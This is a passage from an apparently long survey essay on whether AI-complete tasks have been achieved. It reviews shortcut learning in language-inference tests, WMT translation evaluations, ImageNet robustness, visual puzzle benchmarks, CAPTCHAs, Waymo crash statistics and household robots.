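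HANS has 30,000 such items, generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI. All four were nearly perfect on the half where the shortcut works, but they mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every item wrong in which the two sentences differed only by swapping the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

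Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% on it and 92% on MNLI, though three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), so they weren't using the shortcut.

BERT's training data explains much of its failure. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 examples fit the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. Training on these examples therefore does little to push a system toward a better rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. It still failed on some kinds of item that they had left out, so part of the improvement probably came from familiarity with the templates.

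Ordinary fine-tuning still has this effect on BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gets between 1% and 10% of the difficult items right, depending on their type. Some training methods counteract the shortcut without lowering scores on the other half of the test, and the best of these raises accuracy on the difficult items to between 19% and 55%.

### Arguments about Google

The most complete collapse came on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions that could connect them. The system has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, use this example:

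- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- Correct assumption: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- Wrong assumption: All other search engines redirect to Google.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, claimed that a system could not solve it by simply looking at the words. BERT's best run reached 77%, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because BERT had just 1,210 training examples and no obvious source for the background knowledge. When they showed BERT only the two assumptions it had to choose between, without the argument, its best run still scored 71%. Part of the explanation was that when only one assumption contained the word "not", that assumption was correct 61% of the time.

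They then added a reversed copy of every item. In the copy, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the correct assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't be used to predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension." The evidence supports this conclusion well for this task, because a system that understood even some of the arguments should have scored above chance on the balanced set. The paper gives no human score for the balanced items, but anyone who can follow the original argument about Google should be able to follow the reversed one.

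### How newer models do

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 82% on HANS without being shown any training examples, compared with 52% for the paper's fine-tuned BERT. GPT-4o can't be relying only on word overlap, because even if it answered every item correctly in the half where that shortcut works, it would need 64% in the other half to reach 82% overall. It scored higher than McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers but well below the linguists.

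More recent evidence on inference comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight language models. They removed all the nouns from the items, which leaves many of them difficult or impossible for a person to answer. A system that depends on the meaning should therefore lose most of its advantage over guessing. They measured how much of it remained:

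*R* = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (intact score − chance)

Some of the results for MNLI and ANLI are below, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison. ANLI is a newer inference test whose writers tried to fool strong models, so it contains fewer clues that give away the answer. The *R* columns show how much of its performance each system kept after the nouns were removed.

| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, *R* | ANLI, intact | ANLI, *R* |
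|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Without the nouns, Grok 4.7 fell from about 72% to 50% on MNLI and from about 78% to 50% on ANLI. The nouns carried information that anyone would need, so these drops don't indicate a weakness. It is more revealing that the seven models that answer without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. MNLI evidently still contains clues that modern models can use without the nouns.

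Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI. The developers of OLMo, one of the model families tested, have published its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for the test items. They found about 72% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of those from MNLI, the opposite of what would be expected from memorisation. When nouns were removed, models also did no better on items whose premises were in the data than on other items.

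The researchers then made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its usual giveaways. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When the researchers instead removed function words such as "not", which carry many of the giveaways, the advantage reversed. This is good evidence that the giveaways come from the way people write such items rather than from leaked answers.

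The models may not rely on these clues when they have the whole sentence. Someone who sees only "Nobody is ___ the ___" might sensibly guess "contradiction" and still read the complete sentence properly. ANLI is more informative on this point because its items have fewer clues. The seven models that answer directly scored between 10 and 37 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI. Grok 4.7 scored higher on ANLI, though the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

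MNLI scores are also no longer a good measure of which model is better. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 2026, scored 10 points or more below the original BERT. A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model how the crowd workers distinguished "neutral" from "contradiction", and a model without fine-tuning lacks that information. The wording of the instructions may also affect scores. GPT-4o scored 81.5% in this study and 91% in the one by Min and colleagues, who also found that adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt lowered its score to 75%.

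### What a test of understanding would need

Even a model that passed every test in this section without shortcuts might not understand what it read. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text would not. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and a system that sees only expressions has no access to the speaker's intent.

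Sugawara and Tsugita describe a thought experiment by Bender and Koller about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually takes one person's place. It can manage small talk. But when the other person asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do about an approaching bear, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or bears are, and Bender and Koller expect its answers to reveal this.

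Critics reply that the thought experiment doesn't prove the octopus must fail. Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson point out that a model trained on the web might well have learned how to fend off a bear with a stick. They also argue that understanding takes many forms, so failing at one doesn't rule out the rest. Sugawara and Tsugita add that many people would give poor advice about a bear, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English.

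What each side would accept as evidence matters more for benchmark design than who is right. Bender and Koller's test is a request for help in a new situation, where repeating familiar phrases isn't enough. SQuAD only requires a reader to find the answer in a paragraph or notice that it isn't there, and inference items only require judging how one sentence relates to another. Neither involves such a request, so a perfect score on either would not count against their argument. A tester could instead describe an unfamiliar set of objects, ask for a way to lift a crate with them, and try out the answer.

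Sugawara and Tsugita argue that testers should name a particular ability and the conditions for it, rather than try to measure understanding in general. Testers should then treat a good score as evidence that may persuade a reasonable observer. By that standard, SQuAD is a fair test of finding facts in encyclopedia paragraphs, provided that distracting sentences don't greatly lower a system's score.

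Shapiro pointed out that nobody has well-defined criteria for deciding whether even a person understands a language. In practice, we decide that people understand us after many conversations on subjects that nobody chose in advance. To support the same judgement, a benchmark would have to cover a similar range of subjects and use new items each time, so that a system couldn't rely on memory or on the item writers' habits. None of the tests in this section comes close to meeting these requirements.

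### What this means for the three claims

Textual inference is a better candidate for the reduction claim than translation. Gururangan and colleagues mention the common view that question answering, summarisation and many other language tasks reduce to it. Yes-or-no problems show the idea most clearly. For example, the premise can contain the rules of chess and a position, and the hypothesis can be "White can force checkmate in three moves". The premise could also be a set of axioms and the hypothesis a theorem. McCarthy noticed that no machine can solve every problem of this kind, and people can't either. As with translation, test scores can't settle whether the reduction claim is true.

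The system claim fails for the benchmarks themselves, because the fine-tuned systems that beat the human scores between 2018 and 2021 could do little else. But this doesn't refute the claim for reading, since shortcuts explain a good part of what those systems achieved. GPT-4o's result on HANS is a better counterexample, at least for inference between short sentences. The model did as well as crowd workers on items designed to defeat the main shortcut, and few people would say that it matched humans on most cognitive tasks. A defender of the claim can answer that the linguists' 97% is the proper standard, and that reading a novel or a contract involves far more than comparing two sentences. Both points are reasonable, so the claim remains open for reading in the full sense.

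The development claim still stands. As with the Winograd schemas, the method that worked carried over to today's general-purpose models. But it is hard to say when machines learned to read. If they could really read in 2019, researchers have had seven years to take the "very short step" to general intelligence, but only about two if the 2019 scores came mostly from shortcuts and the ability arrived with models like GPT-4o.

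## Machine translation and word senses

About 25 years before anyone called a task AI-complete, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that machines know too little about the world to ever translate as well as people. His argument is still much of the case for calling translation AI-complete, and it applies equally to word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which meaning of a word the writer intended.

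### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gives the example of a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Readers immediately choose the playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

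Bar-Hillel explained that readers understand "The box was in the pen" because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. This fact is not in the story around the sentence, and no dictionary available to the machine at the time contained it.

Other researchers hoped that neighbouring words would be enough to identify a word's sense. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that a reader who sees enough words on either side of a word can always decide what it means. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, but that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to computers. In his example, a program that has learned to connect "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but will wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". The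 two sentences contain the same words, so the pair works much like the Winograd schemas that Levesque proposed fifty years later.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded to the argument by asking why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought "utterly chimerical". It would also have to infer facts beyond those it stored. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

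This argument combines the claims that good translation requires knowledge of the world and the ability to draw inferences from it, and that no machine will have these in the foreseeable future. Anyone who accepts the first claim but is more hopeful about machines will conclude that translation is AI-complete, because a machine that translates as well as a person must already have that knowledge and ability, and Shapiro's argument about language then applies. By 1998, when Nancy Ide and Jean Véronis surveyed research on word senses, people were describing disambiguation as AI-complete too. Bar-Hillel would probably have agreed that the two tasks belong together, since he pointed out that the problem with "pen" arises before translation proper begins.

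The argument shows that a translator needs *some* facts about the world, but not that it needs all of them or could do anything else with them. Choosing the right sense in his story is also easier than he suggests. The words "toy" and "little" are associated with playpens, so a program could get the answer right without considering size. The inkstand in the pen is a better test, because "inkstand" is associated with the writing instrument, which is the wrong sense.

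Bar-Hillel required output as good as a qualified translator's, with no human correction. He did not know how often sentences like his example occur, and was willing to accept that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that someone who has solved 80% of a problem has nearly finished. He thought the remaining 20% would take many times the effort, and that a few percent would always be out of reach. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that unaided machine translation, even of scientific texts, would never approach the quality of qualified human translators.

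### Neural translators and the claim of 2018

The systems that eventually came close were neural networks that could only translate. They learned from millions of sentences paired with their translations rather than from an encyclopedia, so anything they learned about the sizes of boxes and pens came indirectly, from how people write about them. Google began moving its translation service to such networks in 2016.

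In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached parity with human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Bilingual raters scored translations from a public set of news sentences, one sentence at a time, without knowing which were by people. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference in scores, and found no such difference between its best systems and professional translations.

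Two groups reanalysed the same translations within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the human and machine versions in pairs, either as isolated sentences or as whole documents. The translators had no significant preference as to which version better conveyed the meaning when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. Many errors can't be seen in a single sentence, such as when a translator gives the same company two different names in consecutive sentences.

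Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that part of the Chinese source text had originally been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, so it is easier to translate back into English. When they counted only texts first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine ones. In their study, professional translators judging the translations agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

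The 2018 result holds for isolated sentences, some of them unusually easy, as scored by raters who were not professional translators. It is an achievement for a narrow system, but it falls well below the standard Bar-Hillel had in mind.

### The WMT evaluations

The best current evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference that tests translation systems on new texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, corrected most of the faults in the 2018 testing. They used texts first written in the source language and gave systems and judges whole documents. Much of the material was weeks or months old, such as news from February 2025 and social media posts from March and April, which limits contamination. For news, speech and social media, they also used a program to pick the documents likely to be hardest to translate.

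For most language pairs, judges marked every error in a passage as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for the 13 pairs that used this method and had a human translation for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from Google. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a small language model (7 billion parameters) trained further to specialize in translation.

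| Language pair | Judges | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Japanese | Professionals | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English→Icelandic | Professionals | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| English→Estonian | Professionals | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| English→Chinese | Professionals | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | University | 90.1 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| Czech→German | University | 82.8 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
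| English→Czech | University | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| English→Bhojpuri | Crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
| English→Serbian | Crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| English→Ukrainian | Crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | Crowd | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| English→Russian | Crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| English→Maasai | Crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

Gemini was the best machine system or tied for best in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Of the 15 pairs with human translations, Gemini did significantly better than the human translation in eight and significantly worse in five, with no significant difference in the other two. A year earlier, the leader was another general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won nine of 11 pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Human translations were in the top group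 for seven of those 11 pairs, compared with six of 15 in 2025.

The results vary considerably by language. Many systems scored below 5 on Egyptian Arabic because they tended to write in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya, the systems often produced Swahili. The human translation of the Maasai texts also scored below 10, and the judges' scores correlated at only 0.17, so the Maasai results are almost useless for comparing machines with people.

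Scores also varied by type of text. The best English-to-Russian system scored 95 on fiction, 84 on news and social media, and 77 on speech. Speech was hard partly because the systems could work from automatic transcripts full of mistakes. The high score for fiction is more surprising, because *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) opens with the translation of novels as an example of work that takes imagination and knowledge of the author's life and culture. But the English fiction in the test was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. They also note that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice.

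The second column of the table suggests that the choice of judges still affects the results. Professional translators or linguists judged six pairs that had a human translation, including two scored under a different system (English→Korean and Japanese→Chinese), and the human version came first or tied for first in five. Crowd workers and university annotators judged the other nine, and the human version came first in only one. Toral's finding would predict this pattern. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the professionals also judged Icelandic and Estonian, which have little training text, and different agencies produced the human translations.

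Some of the judging was hasty. The English-to-Ukrainian judges spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word, barely enough time to read the original once, let alone check a translation against it. A researcher found that the Serbian judges had not marked non-existent words as errors, and then re-marked nine versions of 40 documents, including the human translation. The human translation did somewhat better than in the official results, but Gemini still clearly beat it, so poor judging can't explain all of the machines' lead.

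Automatic scoring would have been much more misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this is because its developers had used similar scoring programs to train it. It ranked first automatically in Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3 points out of 100. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three scoring programs chose among translations of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

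### The human translation as a yardstick

Each human translation in these tests is a single version commissioned from an agency, and the quality varies. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT campaigns of 2022 to 2024 in which judges had marked errors in detail. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the passages in the human translations contained at least one error. The worst case was Chinese→English in 2023, the same direction as Microsoft's claim, where the human translation ranked 12th of 16. In 2024, two human translations of the same English texts into German ranked 6th and 9th, so the choice of human translation can move "human level" by several places.

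A second person or a machine can often improve a first translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses an automatic judge to rank the 2026 entries. Translations people wrote from scratch have an average rank of 13.3, compared with 1.3 for machine translations that people had corrected. Without human scores, we can't rule out that the judge favors machine-style wording. Still, a careful editor starting from a good machine draft should produce a better translation than either the editor or the machine could alone.

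This also changes what a comparison with people means. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for the 2026 campaign would be machine output, either corrected by people or selected by a program. Ten of the language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues worked on had no human-made reference. They entered their own selection of machine translations in the campaign. Human judges rated it level with the strongest systems where the translations came from a leading general-purpose model, and up to 17 points lower where they did not.

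### Choosing among dictionary senses

Word-sense disambiguation tests the problem with "pen" on its own. In the usual test, a program reads a word in a sentence and picks one of its meanings from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. WordNet draws very fine distinctions, and trained annotators choose the same sense at most about 80% of the time. Researchers long treated this figure as a ceiling, because a program that matches the answer key on 80% of words does about as well as a second annotator would.

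Michele Bevilacqua and Roberto Navigli reported passing 80% in 2020, with a narrow system that combined a language model with WordNet's network of related meanings. Marco Maru and colleagues (2022) then collected the words that all the best systems had missed and built harder test sets, on which scores dropped sharply. Uncommon senses caused many of the errors. Bar-Hillel had predicted this kind of failure. He wrote that if a Russian word in chemistry papers almost always has the same English equivalent, a program will use that equivalent in the exceptional case too, producing a sentence that makes sense but is wrong.

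Large language models seem to have reduced this weakness. A 2025 study by Domenico Meconi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were about as accurate as the specialised systems on the standard test, and did better on difficult words and unfamiliar subjects. When the models could explain a word's meaning in their own words instead of picking a dictionary entry, they were nearly always right. Much of the gap between 80% and 100% may therefore come from how the dictionary divides meanings, since two people can understand a sentence equally well and still disagree about which of WordNet's eight entries fits it.

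### Specialists, generalists and the system claim

The system claim is false for translation if human level means the quality of translation that an agency delivers. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than the human version in seven of the 15 language pairs. Algharb, another specialist, made from a 14-billion-parameter model, came first in English→Chinese, ahead of Gemini and six points above the human translation. Models of that size fall far short of people on many tasks, so it matters little that both started out as general language models. Shy-hunyuan-MT's failure in Bhojpuri doesn't support the claim either, since few professional translators know Bhojpuri.

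The claim survives under a stricter standard. When professionals judged translations, they usually rated the human ones higher, and a corrected translation may be better than anything a person or machine writes unaided. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that their human translations, made for a test set, did not go through the checks that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. Nobody has shown that a narrow system can match translations checked that carefully.

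The general-purpose models' lead is only weak support for the claim, because it may not come from their breadth. Many of the specialists were small, partly because one of the competition's two tracks limited models to 20 billion parameters. Gemini, by contrast, worked through its translations at length before answering and cost about eight times as much to run as GPT-4.1. Even so, specialists came first or tied for first among the machines in five of the 16 pairs. Measuring how much of the lead is due to breadth would require a specialist of Gemini's size.

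Translation supports the development claim better than the earlier cases do, at least in Chow's version, where only the methods have to carry over. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper. They designed it for translation and tested it mainly on that. But researchers applied it to other tasks within a year or so, before machines had matched people at translating whole documents, so it is hard to say when Bostrom's "very short step" should be measured from.

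## Vision, driving and household robots

Shapiro's list of AI-complete areas includes vision and robotics as well as language, and Elon Musk has made a similar claim about driving. Machines name the objects in photographs about as well as people do, and in a few American cities they drive with far fewer crashes than people, but they still fail at much ordinary housework.

### How broadly to interpret an image

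Shapiro defines vision as interpreting the images that fall on a retina or a camera lens, and calls it AI-complete only "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". One of his examples is a printed page. Office scanners have for decades interpreted such pages in the narrow sense of identifying the letters. But if interpreting a page means understanding the text, then vision includes reading, and is AI-complete if reading is.

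The broad meaning also allows a seemingly easy proof of the reduction claim, but one that works only because the system can already answer questions. One could print any question on a sheet of paper, hold it up to the camera, and count the answer as part of the interpretation. Yampolskiy's argument about speech works in much the same way.

At the narrow end, Shapiro mentions researchers who ask how to reconstruct an object from the light it reflects. A program could do that without knowing what the object is or what it is for. The best-known vision benchmark tests a task in between, naming the object in a photograph.

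### The ImageNet record

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its annual contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 categories and gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs for training. The organisers counted a system as correct on a test photograph if any of its five guesses matched the label.

The winner's error rate in the ImageNet image classification challenge was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. It fell to 15% in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won by a wide margin, then to 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017.

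The usual human baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 more. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12% wrong. Both had to remember a list of categories that includes about 120 breeds of dog, so the baseline partly measures how well someone has learned the list.

### New photographs and odd textures

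In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on this new test, ImageNetV2, than on the original. The networks ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, which suggests that the gains from years of competition on the old test did not come simply from memorisation.

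Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the 11.7-point drop came from a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the photographs. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points unexplained. But when Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people to label the original and new sets, the people were equally accurate on both, while every network did worse on the new one. Only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five people, so by this stricter baseline, networks reached human level on ImageNet in about 2020 rather than 2015.

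Andrei Barbu and colleagues made a harder test, ObjectNet, by asking people to photograph household objects at home from unusual angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its back. Networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Ali Borji later recovered 10 to 15 of those points by cropping each photograph to the object, so clutter explains less than half of the drop.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues found one reason why the networks were fragile. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet did so 22% of the time, so it would usually label the cat an elephant. Texture is a good shortcut in ordinary photographs, where elephant skin nearly always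 comes with an elephant. After the team retrained the network on pictures with misleading textures, it relied mostly on shape.

Broader training helped too. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. With one guess per image, CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet both scored 76% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72% and the older network 33%, a gap that could not be seen in their ImageNet scores.

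The system claim fails for naming objects in typical web photographs, because the networks that matched people at this task could only choose a name from a list. Their accuracy dropped on new photographs, which shows that they had not matched people at recognising objects in general. Recognising objects is also only a small part of what Shapiro meant by interpretation.

### Simple visual tests

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can explain a diagram or describe a scene, so they come closer to Shapiro's broad meaning. But they have done surprisingly badly on tests that children find easy.

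*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that require little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures, or counting shapes. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, well behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On the questions about connecting lines, it scored 13%, compared with 89.5% for adults. The same model family scores about 93% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, so a high score on questions that look difficult does not imply that a model has basic visual skills.

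The gap was even wider on ActiveVision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces this benchmark, which is designed to require more than one look at each picture. One task is to follow a rope through its crossings and list the labels along the way. Another is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. A program generates each puzzle and its answer, and an image model turns the puzzle into a realistic picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best-scoring model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% (9 of 85 items), and Claude Fable 5 got 3 items right.

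With only five items per task, individual task scores are imprecise, but chance cannot explain an 85-point gap. The high human scores also suggest that the image model did not spoil many puzzles. Coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs, solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents often failed to notice when those programs went wrong.

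Both teams think such capable models fail because they rely too much on what they can put into words. A tangle of rope is hard to describe precisely, so a model that reasons from a description loses information it needs. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for another explanation, that the software presents the picture to the model at an unsuitable scale.

A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each one as a "visual token", a list of numbers. Zhan and colleagues gave a model strips of small objects spread over ten token positions. The model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten objects, 27% of the time when there were exactly ten, and never when there were twelve or more. Yet a simple classifier trained to read the same tokens recovered every count, which shows that the model had received the information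 but could not use it.

They then enlarged or shrank each picture according to how much fine detail it contained. This adds no information and requires no retraining, but it raised the BabyVision score of one model, Kimi K3, from 55% to 74%. The score reached 81% when the model could also zoom in on parts of the picture and see each close-up next to the full picture. The other three models they tested ended up between 59% and 78%.

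Part of the gap between models and people on BabyVision therefore came from how the pictures were prepared, and better software around the model removed that part. Leaked answers probably don't explain the gain, because the same model answered the same questions before and after the change. Nobody has shown that resizing would help as much on ActiveVision, where many tasks require following a long path without losing one's place.

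Models can do better than people on other visual tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models with people on 210 portraits, some real and some made by AI. No model beat the average of adults in their twenties and thirties in June 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did in July, the same month that Zhang and colleagues reported Claude Fable 5's result of 3 out of 85. That combination would be very strange in a person, and it means that success on one visual benchmark is poor evidence about the others.

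### CAPTCHAs as a wager

CAPTCHAs were built on visual problems that their designers expected machines to fail. Luis von Ahn and colleagues argued in 2003 that websites could use a CAPTCHA to tell people from programs until somebody wrote a program that could pass it, and that such a program would be progress on a hard AI problem.

The bet relied on their definition of a hard problem as one that no current program solves and that the field agrees is hard. A program solves a problem if it is right with probability at least δ and never takes longer than a time limit τ. Some fraction of people must also be right with probability above δ.

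For a text CAPTCHA, the instances might be all the distorted six-letter images that a website's software can produce. If δ is 0.8 and τ is 30 seconds, a program has to read at least 80% of the images within 30 seconds each. Yampolskiy notes that the definition sets no time limit for people.

Under this definition, a problem can stop being hard as soon as someone writes the right program, even though the problem itself hasn't changed. General intelligence is also not part of the definition. It is close to the Jargon File's looser sense of AI-complete, "just too hard", but adds a test that anyone can run.

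Programs learned to read distorted-text CAPTCHAs fairly quickly. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik reported that their program read 92% of the images from EZ-Gimpy, an early CAPTCHA. In 2014 Google reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest distorted text from its own CAPTCHA service. A 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues found that people solved between 50% and 84% of distorted-text CAPTCHAs, well below the best published results for programs.

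Narrow programs succeeded at reading distorted text, so this task, which Joe Shipman had suggested as AI-complete, does not require a generally intelligent system. Von Ahn and colleagues were right that breaking a CAPTCHA would mean progress in AI, but the progress was mostly in reading text in images. Experts' agreement that the problem was hard was weak evidence of how much intelligence it required.

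### Driverless cars

In July 2021 Musk, whose company Tesla was developing self-driving software, wrote that generalised self-driving requires solving a large part of real-world AI, because nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality. A driver may meet a fallen tree, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a child chasing a ball. Musk's claim resembles the system claim but is weaker, because he wrote "a large part" of AI rather than all of it.

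The largest set of published safety data on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the taxi service owned by Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

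| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for the statistical uncertainty of such a small count, the reduction is at least about 85%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

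The human figures cover everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. They include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so an attentive, sober driver would do better than this average. Waymo has no matching crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Human drivers' older cars explain little of the difference. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent car models.

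People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires and has published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

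The places where the cars drive are a more serious limit. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The cars can also contact a remote human agent for help in confusing situations. Waymo says the agent supplies information and the car remains autonomous, but the crash rates measure the cars and the remote staff together.

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still handle unusual situations poorly, because a stationary car seldom injures anyone. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and some Waymo cars stopped and held up traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had handled thousands of dark junctions but had sent so many requests for confirmation that its staff fell behind.

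Waymo's system is narrow because it can only drive a car. If the standard is the safety of the average driver, it refutes the system claim for driving on city streets in these areas with remote help. It doesn't refute Musk's claim, because he specified *generalised* self-driving before these results existed. To refute that, a narrow system would have to drive wherever people do, including on snowy mountain roads, and handle surprises on its own.

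### Household robots

Shapiro thought that robots combining vision, planning and language were the most direct way to work on general intelligence, and reported that research groups had periodically built such robots to test the state of AI. Researchers now use household chores for the same purpose, and success rates depend greatly on how much the test differs from training.

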